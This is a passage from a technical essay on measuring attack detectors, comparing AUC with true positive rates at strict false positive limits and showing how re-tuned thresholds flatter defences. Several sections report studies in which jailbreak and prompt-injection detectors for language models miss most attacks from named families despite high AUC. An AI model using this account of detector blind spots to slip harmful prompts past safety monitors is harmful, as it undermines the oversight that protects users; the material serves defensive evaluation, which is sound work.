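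With q = 0.1 and a fall of 1, the AUC is 0.9 × 0.921 + 0.1 × 0.760 = 0.905. The TPR at each threshold is also a weighted mean, with the same weights.

A combined AUC can hide a detector's complete failure on one kind of attack. Suppose 95% of the attacks in a test set are old ones, on which the detector has an AUC of 0.99. The other 5% come from an adaptive attacker who has reduced the AUC on them to 0.5. The combined AUC is still 0.97, so testers need a separate curve for each kind of attack.

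The formula also works if the attacker chooses which positives to alter, but the first AUC must then be calculated from only the unaltered positives. These may be harder or easier to detect than the average positive.

### How high the AUC can stay

An earlier section gave an upper limit on the AUC of a classifier with an FPR of a and a TPR of b:

AUC ≤ 1 − a(1 − b)

A classifier can have a TPR of 0 at an FPR of 1% and still have an AUC as high as 0.99. In the model with two bell curves, this would happen if all positives scored just below 2.33. The AUC would rise from 0.921 to 0.99, even though the filter would no longer catch any positives. No sensible attacker would do this, because it would require raising the scores of the 63% of positives that the filter already missed.

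The same inequality gives the lowest TPR that a known AUC guarantees at an FPR of a:

b ≥ 1 − (1 − AUC)/a

A classifier with an AUC of 0.99 can still have a TPR of 0 at an FPR of 1%. The next table shows the AUC needed to guarantee a given TPR.

| FPR | AUC that guarantees a TPR of 50% | AUC that guarantees a TPR of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| 0.1% | 0.9995 | 0.9999 |

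These figures are for the worst possible ROC curve. If the scores of the two classes follow normal distributions of equal variance, an AUC of 0.995 is enough for a TPR of 90% at an FPR of 1%. That can't be relied on under attack, because an attacker who knows the threshold can distort the scores around it.

*Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests jailbreak detectors, which look for prompts meant to make a language model break its safety rules. It measures changes in ranking with AUC and, separately, changes at the chosen operating point with TPR.

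### Attacks on the negatives

Attackers can also raise the scores of harmless inputs. For example, they might flood a network monitor with harmless traffic that resembles an attack, so that analysts waste time on false alarms and overlook the real intrusion.

Suppose a perfect detector scores 1,000 attacks above 1,000,000 harmless events. An attacker then raises the scores of 1,000 harmless events above those of all the attacks. Each attack still outscores 999,000 of the harmless events, so the AUC is 0.999. But an analyst who investigates the 1,000 highest-scoring events will find no attacks.

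Average precision shows the damage much more clearly. The highest-scoring attack ranks 1,001st, so the precision there is 1/1,001. At the k-th attack, it is k/(1,000 + k). Average precision is the mean of these values over all 1,000 attacks, which is close to 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31.

| | AUC | Average precision | Precision when the detector catches every attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmless events pushed up | 1 | 1 | 100% |
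| 1,000 pushed up | 0.999 | 0.31 | 50% |
| 10,000 pushed up | 0.99 | 0.05 | 9% |

An attacker could also lower the AUC to 0.999 by hiding one of the 1,000 attacks below all the harmless events. The average precision would then be 0.999, and the analyst would find 999 attacks among the top 1,000 scores. The AUC is the same in both situations because each puts one million pairs in the wrong order.

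When 1,000 harmless events score highest, the damage depends on how many false alarms the operator can accept. The detector still catches every attack at an FPR of 0.1%, but it catches none at any lower FPR.

Attacks on negatives are common in biometrics, where genuine users are the positives and impostors are the negatives. An impostor who presents a fake fingerprint is therefore trying to raise a negative's score. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) simulates such attacks on a system that combines a face matcher with a fingerprint matcher. At every threshold, the system accepts the same share of genuine users as before but more impostors, so the whole ROC curve moves to the right. At one operating point, a fake face raises the FPR to 0.10 and a fake fingerprint to about 0.70. An impostor can therefore defeat the system by faking only one trait, even though checking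 two was supposed to make it safer.

That study compares points with the same TPR. Since the attack doesn't change the scores of genuine users, these points also have the same threshold. If an attack changes only the scores of positives, the points to compare are those with the same FPR. If it changes the scores of both classes, neither rate identifies the old threshold, so the evaluator has to mark that threshold on both curves.

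### How accuracy can fall while AUC rises

Hou, Xu and colleagues (2022) warn in *AdAUC* that attacks designed to reduce accuracy may fail to reduce AUC. In their example, accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.6 while AUC rises from 0.714 to 0.762.

The ten examples used in earlier sections, ranked P P N N N N N N P N, can reproduce these figures. With a threshold of 0.95, the classifier labels only the top example positive. It misses two positives and raises no false alarms, so its accuracy is 0.8. The attack then changes three scores:

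| Example | Score before | Score after | Decision after the attack | Change in correctly ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest positive | 0.95 | 0.94 | New miss | 0 |
| Highest negative | 0.80 | 0.96 | New false alarm | −2 |
| Lowest positive | 0.20 | 0.55 | Still a miss | +3 |

The new ranking is N P P N N P N N N N. Two more decisions are wrong, so accuracy falls to 0.6. But the number of correctly ordered pairs rises from 15 to 16 out of 21, which gives an AUC of 0.762.

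AUC can't rise if every positive's score falls or stays the same and every negative's score rises or stays the same. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the scores of one positive and one negative before the attack, and let r⁺ and r⁻ be their scores afterwards. If r⁺ ≤ s⁺ and r⁻ ≥ s⁻, then

r⁺ − r⁻ ≤ s⁺ − s⁻

A pair is in the right order when this difference is above zero. If it was zero or negative before the attack, it still is afterwards, so no wrongly ordered or tied pair can become correct. A wrongly ordered pair can't become a tie either, so the AUC can only fall or stay the same.

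When the AUC rises, therefore, at least one positive must have moved up or one negative must have moved down. An attacker who wants more errors has no reason to move an example this way if the classifier already gets it right. If the attack never does so, any example that moved this way must be one the classifier had already misclassified. In the table it is the lowest positive, which the classifier missed both before and after the attack. Its rise does not change accuracy, but it corrects the order of three pairs.

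An attack can also lower the AUC without changing the accuracy. If an attacker lowers only the second positive's score, from 0.90 to 0.05, the accuracy stays at 0.8 because the classifier was already missing that positive. The positive used to outscore all seven negatives and now outscores none, so the number of correctly ordered pairs drops from 15 to 8 and the AUC from 0.714 to 0.381.

Hou and colleagues constructed their example, so it doesn't show how often real attacks raise the AUC. Standard white-box attacks try to worsen the score of every example, including those the classifier already gets wrong. If the AUC rises under such an attack, the tester should check whether the attack is working properly. A small fall doesn't prove that the classifier is robust, because an attack designed to lower the AUC might have lowered it much further.

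### An attacker who changes only the prevalence

In the game by Cárdenas and Baras described in the opening section, the attacker changes only the prevalence, and the operator can hold the error rate to 40% by ignoring a random minority of alarms and following the rest. Looking at all the rules available to the operator shows why no policy can guarantee a lower rate.

The intrusion detector in the game has a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.5. The operator can use one of four rules to decide whether to investigate each event. A decision is wrong if the operator ignores an attack or investigates a harmless event. The table gives the probability of a wrong decision when the prevalence of attacks is p.

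| Rule | Probability of error | No attacks (p = 0) | p = 2/5 | Only attacks (p = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never investigate | p | 0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Investigate after an alarm | 0.5 − 0.25p | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Investigate if there is no alarm | 0.5 + 0.25p | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Always investigate | 1 − p | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |

The operator commits to a policy, and the attacker then chooses p with full knowledge of it. If the operator always follows the alarms, the worst case is an error rate of 50%. Mixing two rules at random does better. Suppose the operator follows the alarms with probability π and otherwise doesn't investigate. The probability of error is then

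(1 − π) × p + π × (0.5 − 0.25p) = 0.5π + (1 − 1.25π) × p

At π = 4/5, the term with p disappears and the error rate is 2/5 whatever the attacker does. No mixture of the four rules can guarantee a lower error rate, because an attacker who chooses p = 2/5 causes an error rate of at least 2/5 under each rule, and therefore under any mixture.

The mixture has an FPR of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and a TPR of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so it misses a share of attacks equal to its FPR. This is why p has no effect. In general, the probability of error is

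p × (1 − TPR) + (1 − p) × FPR

The error rate is the mean of the miss rate and the FPR, weighted by the share p of inputs that are attacks and the share 1 − p that are not. If the two rates are equal, the error rate is the same for every p. In the model with two bell curves, both rates are 16% at a threshold of 1, so the error rate is also 16%. At the stricter threshold of 2.33, the error rate is 1% if there are no attacks and 63% if every input is an attack. The AUC is 0.921 in all these cases.

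An operator may need something other than a guaranteed error rate. If the operator always follows the alarms, the attacker raises the error rate most by never attacking, because half of all harmless events then cause a needless investigation, but an intruder who wants to get into a network gains nothing from that. The mixed policy also lets 40% of attacks through, compared with 25% if the operator follows every alarm.

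The guarantee also assumes that misses and false alarms are equally bad. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the best mixture is to follow the alarms with probability 1/3 and investigate everything with probability 2/3, which gives a TPR of 92% and an FPR of 83%. The expected cost per event is 0.83 times the cost of a false alarm at every p. An operator with such a poor detector must investigate most harmless events to be protected against every attack rate.

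### Why a re-tuned threshold flatters the defence

In the prevalence game, the operator moves first. An evaluation that selects the threshold on attacked data reverses the order, because it lets the defender respond to a finished attack. This can only make the defence look better or leave it the same:

lowest error when the attacker moves first ≤ lowest error when the defender moves first

In the game with four rules, for example, the lowest worst-case error is 50% if the operator must commit to a single rule without mixing. If the attacker must first commit to a value of p, the operator can always keep the error to 40% or less. Similarly, the attack that moves caught positives to just below the threshold reduces the TPR to 0 if the threshold stays fixed. A tester who re-tunes the threshold after the attack would report a TPR of 37%, as if the attack had no effect.

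Re-tuning the threshold on attacked data can even make a successful attack look like an improvement. In the model with two bell curves, the threshold of 2.33 gives a balanced accuracy of 68% before the attack and 54% after the attack lowers the scores of all positives by 1. The threshold with the highest balanced accuracy on the attacked data is 0.5, which gives 69%. A tester who re-tunes would report a balanced accuracy one percentage point higher than the operator had before the attack, although the FPR at the new threshold is 31%.

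An operator facing a new attack has no labelled examples for finding that threshold. Restoring a chosen FPR is easier because it requires only harmless inputs.

Selecting the best threshold on the test data also makes a detector look more accurate than it is. If a detector gives random scores to 50 attacks and 50 harmless inputs, it will be right about 56% of the time on average at the threshold that works best on those 100 inputs. With five attacks and five harmless inputs, the average is 65%. On new data, the same detector would be right 50% of the time.

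#### What re-tuning can diagnose

Results with a re-tuned threshold are still useful for showing whether the fault lies in the threshold or in how the detector ranks examples. *Diff-DDoS* (2026) tested detectors of attacks on 5G networks. On one attack, a flood of text messages, a detector had an F1 of only 4.82% at the usual threshold of 0.5, even though its AUC was 1.0. With a threshold of 0.05, the F1 rose to 99.55%. The detector had learned to recognise the attack, but nearly all of the attack scores were below 0.5. For silent calls, another attack in the study, the problem was the ranking itself, as the average AUC was 0.85 after retraining and the F1 was only 48.5% even with a re-tuned threshold.

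The study chose the new threshold on half of the attack images and tested it on the other half, which avoids the bias of tuning on test data. But both halves came from the same attack generator. The F1 of 99.55% therefore applies to an operator who already has examples of this attack, and another attack might push the scores below 0.05.

A stricter test sets the threshold before the attack and keeps it fixed. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three prompt-injection detectors this way, setting each threshold so that 99% of the harmless prompts in one collection scored below it. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack.

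Biswas also measured the detectors' scores for the attacks they missed, which averaged between 0 and 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such low scores matter if another program treats the score as a probability that the input is dangerous. They reveal little about the AUC, because harmless prompts may have even lower scores. Missed attacks also score below the threshold by definition, so if the threshold is low, their scores must be low too.

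#### Choosing a threshold with attacks in mind

*Biometrics Evaluation under Spoofing Attacks* (Chingovska, Anjos and Marcel, 2014) discusses the same problem for face recognition. It distinguishes ordinary impostors, who claim to be somebody else but show their own face, from attackers who show a fake, such as a photograph of the real user. Many researchers had chosen one threshold for ordinary impostors and another for fakes, and reported the error rates at each. But a system in use has only one threshold and no information about which kind of impostor is present.

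To illustrate the difference, suppose the scores of ordinary impostors, fakes and genuine users follow normal distributions with means of 0, 2 and 4 and a standard deviation of 1 each.

| Threshold chosen for | Threshold | Genuine users rejected | Ordinary impostors accepted | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary impostors only | 2.00 | 2% | 2% | 50% |
| Fakes only | 3.00 | 16% | 0.1% | 16% |
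| Both, with equal weight | 2.78 | 11% | 0.3% | 22% |

Someone who used separate thresholds for ordinary impostors and fakes would report that the system rejects 2% of genuine users, accepts 2% of ordinary impostors and accepts 16% of fakes. No single threshold gives all three rates. At the threshold that gives the first two, the system accepts half of the fakes.

Chingovska and colleagues also criticise evaluations that set the threshold for ordinary impostors and then keep it for fakes. They consider this unfair to a system whose designers expect both. Their solution is to choose the threshold on separate development data, using a weighted FPR:

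weighted FPR = ω × share of fakes accepted + (1 − ω) × share of ordinary impostors accepted

The weight ω stands for how common or how harmful fakes are likely to be. It might be low at a supervised airport gate and high for a phone that anyone can pick up. A second weight, β, balances the weighted FPR against the rejection rate, which is the share of genuine users the system rejects. The threshold is set where β × weighted FPR is closest to (1 − β) × the rejection rate. In the last row of the table, both weights are 0.5. The researchers then measure the errors on test data and plot them for a range of values of ω or β.

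Pooling fakes with ordinary impostors would give the fakes too little weight. Testers usually create ordinary impostor attempts by comparing each person's images with everyone else's records. With 50 people and one fake per genuine image, there are 49 ordinary attempts for every fake. The weighted-mean rule also applies to negatives, so fakes get only 2% of the weight in the pooled AUC. Even if every fake outscored every genuine user, the AUC would fall by no more than 0.02.

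The same researchers warn against choosing between two systems by reading their ROC curves at the same FPR. This uses the test data to set each system's threshold, and the operator might not have chosen either threshold in advance.

Designers can reasonably include attacks in the development data if they know what to expect. They still need examples of those attacks and a guess at ω, and including them does not guarantee protection against unforeseen attacks. The test with a fixed threshold is still more realistic for those.

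Naveiro and colleagues prepared their spam filter for attacks without collecting attacked messages. For each incoming message, the filter considers all the original messages that a spammer could have turned into it by adding one word, and how likely the spammer would be to make each change. Its accuracy on attacked mail was above 90%, higher than the standard filter's on unaltered mail. Its accuracy stayed above 87% when the simulated spammers' beliefs about the filter differed from those its design assumed, but these spammers could still add only one word to each message.

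## Detection at low false positive rates

Most security systems can tolerate few false alarms. A mail provider that handles a million harmless messages a day would block 10,000 of them at an FPR of 1% and 1,000 at 0.1%. Only a narrow strip at the left edge of the ROC graph matters to such a provider, and the strip up to an FPR of 1% can add at most 0.01 to the AUC. Many security researchers therefore measure this strip separately.

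### TPR at a fixed FPR

The simplest measure is the TPR at a fixed FPR. The evaluator chooses a limit α, such as 1%, finds the lowest threshold t at which the FPR is no higher than α, and reports the TPR there:

TPR at FPR α = P(S⁺ ≥ t), where P(S⁻ ≥ t) = α

With 1,000 negatives and a 1% limit on the false positive rate, the threshold goes just above the eleventh-highest negative score. Ten negatives then cause false alarms, and the TPR is the share of positives at or above the threshold.

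If the evaluator sets the threshold on the test negatives, the result is a point on the ROC curve. An operator has to set the threshold beforehand on other negatives, called calibration data. The limit is then a nominal FPR, and the realised FPR on new inputs may be higher or lower.

Research on detecting unfamiliar inputs often uses the reverse measure, the FPR at a TPR of 95%. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, applied it to eight detectors of faults in a simulated lunar lander, and the best had an average FPR of 38%. This measure suits cases where almost every positive must be found, but a mail filter could not run at an FPR that high.

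### Partial AUC

The partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen FPR:

pAUC(α) = ∫₀^α TPR(u) du

Here TPR(u) is the height of the curve at an FPR of u. A perfect classifier has a partial AUC of α and random guessing has α²/2, so with a limit of 1% the values run from 0.00005 to 0.01. The usual rescaling, which McClish proposed in 1989, gives 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier, like the full AUC:

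rescaled pAUC = ½ × [1 + (pAUC − α²/2) / (α − α²/2)]

If we instead divide the partial AUC by α, we get the average TPR over the range. The next table shows these measures for the two earlier models with bell curves, which have the same AUC.

| | Positives with standard deviation 1 | Positives with standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| TPR at an FPR of 5% | 64% | 78% |
| TPR at an FPR of 1% | 37% | 66% |
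| TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | 14% | 51% |
| Average TPR up to an FPR of 1% | 26% | 60% |
| Rescaled partial AUC up to an FPR of 1% | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| FPR at a TPR of 95% | 36% | 55% |

The classifier with the more varied positives is better on every measure of the ROC curve's left edge but worse at a TPR of 95%. The values 26% and 0.63 describe the same area on different scales, so a paper that reports a partial AUC needs to state its scale as well as its limit.

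A partial AUC depends on many thresholds, so it is less sensitive than a single TPR to the exact position of any one threshold. *LeakBoost* (2026) gives this stability as a reason for using the partial AUC. But the partial AUC can hide an attack in the same way as the full AUC. The attack from the previous section moves the score of every detected positive to just below a threshold with an FPR of 1%. This lowers the TPR at that threshold from 37% to 0, but lowers the average TPR up to an FPR of 5% only from 48% to 43%.

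### The argument from membership inference

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien and colleagues argued for evaluating classifiers at low FPRs, and much current practice follows them. Membership inference is a privacy attack in which someone with a trained model and a record, such as a patient's file, tries to work out whether the record was in the model's training data. The attacker runs the classifier being evaluated, and the positives are the records that were in the training data, called members.

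Researchers had mostly judged these attacks by AUC or by accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. The first identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first does real harm. The first attack's AUC is also close to chance. The paper gives it as about 51%, although the weighted-mean rule from the previous section gives 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5, or 50.05%.

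A real attack showed the opposite pattern. Models usually have a lower loss (error) on their training examples, so a simple attack labels every low-loss example a member. Against an image classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, this attack was right about 60% of the time. Only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss were members, while all of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members. The attack could confidently identify non-members but not members, and at every FPR below 20% its TPR was no better than guessing.

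Some images are easy for any model, whether or not it was trained on them, so high confidence alone is weak evidence that an image was in the training data. Carlini and colleagues therefore built an attack, LiRA, that scores each image relative to how other models perform on it. They trained 256 models on random halves of the data, so that each image was in the training set of half the models. For each image, they fitted one bell curve to the confidence of the models trained on it and another to the confidence of the rest. The score is the height of the first curve divided by the height of the second, both measured at the target model's confidence.

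| Attack on the CIFAR-10 model | Accuracy | TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | TPR at an FPR of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loss attack | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Song and Mittal | 59.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Sablayrolles and colleagues | 56.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 2.2% |

The attack by Long and colleagues has the lowest accuracy in the table but the second-highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. LiRA has a TPR of 8.4% at that FPR, so if half of the candidate records are members, almost 99% of the records it classifies as members are members.

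Carlini and colleagues prefer the TPR at a fixed FPR to precision because an attacker often doesn't know what share of records are members. They also recommend drawing the whole ROC curve with logarithmic axes, which give the range from 0.001% to 0.01% as much space as the range from 10% to 100%. The focus on low FPRs has spread within the field. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes a growing consensus against average accuracy, and *LeakBoost* treats AUC as a supplement to two measures at low FPRs, the TPR and partial AUC.

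The argument applies only partly to filters and detectors. A privacy attack succeeds if it exposes a few people with certainty, so a TPR of 8% is alarming, but a filter with that TPR is nearly useless. Defenders need a low FPR because false alarms create work and cause harm, and they also need a high TPR.

### How many negatives a test needs

A low FPR is hard to measure because it depends on the few highest-scoring negatives. With 1,000 negatives, an FPR of 0.1% means one false alarm. The number of false alarms varies from one sample to the next by roughly its square root, which gives the ranges in the table.

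| Negatives in the test | Expected false alarms at a true FPR of 0.1% | Range in about 95% of tests | Measured FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 to 3 | 0% to 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 4 to 17 | 0.04% to 0.17% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 80 to 120 | 0.08% to 0.12% |

Measuring an FPR of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value therefore takes about 100,000 negatives. Showing only that the FPR is below 0.1% takes fewer. If the FPR were 0.1%, the chance of no false alarms among n independent negatives would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 2,995. So if a detector raises no false alarms on about 3,000 independent negatives, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that its FPR is below 0.1%. If it raises even one, the tester needs more data.

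Carlini and colleagues had 25,000 non-members for each CIFAR-10 model, so they would expect 25 false positives at an FPR of 0.1% but only 0.25 at 0.001%. They repeated each attack ten times, but pooling the runs still gives only 2.5 expected false positives at 0.001%, so their results at that rate are much less precise than those at 0.1%.

Errors in the FPR also carry over to the TPR, multiplied by the slope of the ROC curve, which is often steep at the left edge. In the model with two bell curves of equal width, the slope is 14 at an FPR of 1%, where the TPR is 37%. With 1,000 negatives, the standard error of the FPR is 0.3 percentage points, which adds about 4.5 points of uncertainty to the TPR. Having only 500 positives adds about 2 points. Testing more harmless inputs may therefore improve the reliability of the TPR at a low FPR more than testing additional attacks, whereas the standard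 error of the AUC often depends mainly on the number of positives.

### Jailbreak detectors at a 5% and a 1% limit

*Beyond AUROC* tests these ideas in detail on jailbreak detectors for language models. The researchers tested four detectors that read signals inside the model while it processes a prompt:

- MTK compares the prompt's internal representation, layer by layer, with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmless and half malicious.
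- GradSafe compares gradients, which describe how the model's parameters would change in response to the prompt, with those of safe and unsafe examples.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's internal states.
- A linear probe is a logistic regression trained on the internal representations of MTK's reference prompts.

As a baseline, they added windowed perplexity, which measures how improbable the prompt is under a language model. They ran all five detectors on Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The attacks came from twelve published families: SAA, Zulu, AutoDAN, nanoGCG, DrAttack, IJP, JailJudge, PAIR, TAP and three variants of PAP. None of the attackers adapted to the detectors, and one who did could evade them more often.

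#### Thresholds from curated prompts

The researchers set each threshold for a nominal FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured the realised FPR on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which contains messages from real users.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
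| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK's realised FPR was between 11.6% and 27.2%, or 2.3 to 5.4 times the 5% limit. With 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could produce an FPR of up to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 values are higher. On WildChat, a second collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 exceeded 5%. MTK had a lower FPR when its thresholds came from equally small samples of ToxicChat, so the small calibration set was not the cause.

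The lax thresholds also made the detectors look better at catching attacks. On Llama-2, MTK's average TPR over the twelve families was 96.5% with the Dolly threshold. When the researchers set the threshold on about 1,000 other ToxicChat prompts, the realised FPR fell to 5.4% and the average TPR to 57.0%.

#### High AUC with low TPR

The average conceals large differences between families. The next table shows some of MTK's results with thresholds from real users' prompts.

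| Attack family and model | AUC | TPR at a nominal FPR of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| SAA, Llama-2 | 0.942 | 0.114 |
| SAA, Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.002 |
| SAA, Mistral | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| Zulu, Llama-2 | 0.902 | 0.034 |
| AutoDAN, Llama-2 | 0.969 | 0.936 |
| AutoDAN, Mistral | 0.925 | 0.108 |

For SAA on Llama-2, MTK caught only 11% of the attack prompts despite an AUC of 0.942. If the scores of the SAA and harmless prompts followed two bell curves of equal width, that AUC would give a TPR of about 73% at the same FPR. The AUC is close to 0.952, which the limit derived earlier gives as the highest possible at MTK's TPR and FPR. Most of the SAA prompts must therefore score below the threshold but above nearly all of the harmless prompts that MTK lets through.

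Lowering the threshold slightly confirms this. The TPR rises from 0.114 to 1.000 as the realised FPR rises from 0.054 to 0.076, or from 27 to 38 false alarms among the 500 harmless test prompts. A different sample of harmless prompts could easily have moved the threshold to the other side of the SAA scores, but the miss on Llama-3 was more stable.

All the published SAA prompts contain the same harmful request, so the researchers also built a set with 850 different requests. MTK's TPR on that set was 0.112 for Llama-2 and 0.007 for Llama-3, almost the same as before. Other detectors had similar gaps between AUC and TPR. In 11 of the 16 combinations of an internal detector and a model, at least one family with 50 or more prompts had an AUC of at least 0.85 and a TPR below 0.20. When SAA was excluded, this was still true of nine combinations.

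#### Results at 1%

At a nominal FPR of 1%, no internal detector had an average TPR above 0.416 on any of the models, although average AUCs were as high as 0.962. These are the results for Llama-2:

| Detector | Average AUC | Average TPR at 5% | Average TPR at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.950 | 0.705 | 0.363 |
| GradSafe | 0.937 | 0.697 | 0.220 |
| MTK | 0.935 | 0.570 | 0.125 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.893 | 0.488 | 0.079 |
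| Windowed perplexity | 0.574 | 0.252 | 0.171 |

Perplexity has an AUC barely better than guessing, yet at a 1% false positive rate it detects more attacks than MTK. It detects every SAA prompt, which accounts for about half of its average true positive rate, and does poorly on families whose prompts read like ordinary text. The comparison does not establish how good the detectors themselves are, because some of the versions tested are the researchers' own adaptations. The results at 1% also depend on only 2 to 10 false alarms among the 500 harmless prompts.

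#### Changing the reference prompts

MTK's results also depend on which reference prompts it uses. When the researchers drew new sets of reference prompts on Mistral and kept the test prompts fixed, the TPR for SAA ranged from 0 to 1. They then replaced 200 of the malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA. On Llama-3, this raised the TPR for SAA from 0.002 to 1.000 and lowered the average for the other eleven families from 0.785 to 0.727. On Mistral, it lowered the TPR for SAA from 0.438 to 0.324 and the average for the others from 0.472 to 0.095. A defender who changes the reference prompts to catch one attack family therefore has to retest all the others.

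MTK's developers had published one random seed for each model. The seed determines the reference prompts, among other things. In a comparison of 50 seeds by average AUC, the published seed ranked first on three models and second on the fourth. *Beyond AUROC* draws no conclusion about why the developers chose those seeds, but it recommends reporting results for several sets of reference prompts.

### Ranking failures and threshold failures

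A low TPR at a strict false positive limit can have different causes, which need different remedies. One cause is a ranking failure, in which the detector doesn't score attacks above harmless inputs. HiddenDetect had an AUC of 0.090 for SAA on Llama-3, so it scored most of these attacks below most harmless prompts. No threshold is useful in such a case, so the detector itself has to change.

In a threshold failure, the ranking is good overall but the attacks score below the threshold. Sometimes the threshold is in the wrong place for the current traffic, and recalibrating it on new data will fix the problem. When MTK failed on SAA, however, the threshold was where the 5% false positive limit required it to be, so catching those attacks with the same scores would mean accepting more false positives.

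In an experiment without an attacker, Mittag and colleagues found that the threshold of one detector was too strict. This detector had the highest average AUC, 0.874, but raised an alarm only when a score exceeded the highest score in its calibration data. After a fault began, 334 time steps remained, and the detector took an average of 272 to raise an alarm, counting episodes without an alarm as 334. A detector with an AUC of 0.839 and a less extreme threshold took an average of 49.

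#### Prompt-injection detectors on new data

Biswas's study of prompt-injection detectors contains both kinds of failure. He set each threshold for an FPR of 1% on one collection of prompts and kept it fixed. One test used 150 documents with hidden instructions that change what the model does without any harmful wording. The last column shows the misses after he reset the threshold for an FPR of 1% on harmless documents of the same kind.

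| Detector | AUC | FPR at the fixed threshold | Attacks missed at the fixed threshold | Attacks missed after the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.424 | 39.7% | 69.3% | 99.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86 million parameters | 0.625 | 14.5% | 69.3% | 96.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22 million parameters | 0.585 | 2.7% | 96.7% | 100% |

The fixed thresholds caught some attacks only by also flagging many harmless documents. With the false positive rate back at 1%, the detectors missed almost all of the attacks, which shows that they failed to rank attacks above harmless documents.

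Biswas also asked a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to judge whether each input contained an injection. Its AUC on the same kind of document was 0.909, but at its fixed threshold it missed 80.5% of the attacks. The FPR at that threshold was only 0.1%, so the threshold was stricter than intended. The AUC is not enough to show that the threshold alone was at fault, as Biswas concludes, because it guarantees no minimum TPR at any FPR below 9.1%. The model might still miss many of these attacks at a threshold with an FPR of exactly 1%.

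#### Confident misses

Biswas calls a miss "confident" when the detector gives an attack a score near zero. Any attack missed at a low threshold must have a low score, but the missed attacks scored well below the threshold, averaging between a half and a thirtieth of it, depending on the detector and the kind of attack.

Some designs send uncertain inputs to a human or a slower check. The missed attacks would not reach that check, because their scores look like those of clearly harmless inputs. Biswas also ran the injected documents through two language models, and 41% of the attacks worked on one and 43% on the other. For the two larger detectors, the missed attacks succeeded about as often as the caught ones.

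Calibration error is commonly measured over all examples, which can hide a large error on attacks when attacks are rare. On documents with hidden scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had a calibration error of 0.062 over all examples but 0.907 over the attacks alone. Only 60 of the 838 examples were attacks, so even if the detector had given every attack a score of zero, they could have added at most 60/838, or 0.072, to the overall error.

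### Deepfake detectors: when the AUC collapses

A strong attack can destroy a classifier's ranking of examples, and the damage is then visible from AUC alone. In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) attacked a detector of AI-generated images that had worked well on images from many generators. For the attacks in the table, they altered only the fake images. They also made real images pass as fake, but this took larger changes.

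| Attack | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, smallest possible change to 40% of pixel values | 0.966 | 0.27 |
| White-box, one visible patch covering 1% of the image | 0.966 | 0.085 |
| White-box, change to the generator's internal settings | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Black-box, through a substitute detector | 0.96 | 0.22 |

When the white-box attacker could make the smallest possible change to every pixel, the AUC fell to 0.0005, which means a fake image outscored a real one in only one pair out of 2,000.

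A low AUC guarantees a low TPR at low FPRs, but a high AUC doesn't guarantee a high TPR there. Since TPR × (1 − FPR) can't exceed the AUC, the TPR is at most AUC / (1 − FPR). With an AUC of 0.085, the detector can catch no more than 9% of the fakes at an FPR of 5%, whatever the shape of its ROC curve.

The AUC fell this far because the attacks pushed the scores down as far as they could. Carlini and Farid also tried an attack that looks for the smallest change that gets an image past a threshold with an FPR of 5%. For this attack they report the TPR, which a very small distortion cut to 50% and one five times as large cut to 0.1%. They call 50% "chance performance", but random guessing at an FPR of 5% would give a TPR of only 5%.

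Even ordinary image processing affected the TPR more than the AUC. The AUC stayed above 0.94 after blurring and compression, but Carlini and Farid note that steps such as resizing, cropping and recompression often reduce the detector's TPR by more than ten percentage points. They add that someone who needs a fake profile picture can keep uploading different ones until the detector misses one. With a TPR of 90%, that takes ten attempts on average.

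#### What later work adds about transfer

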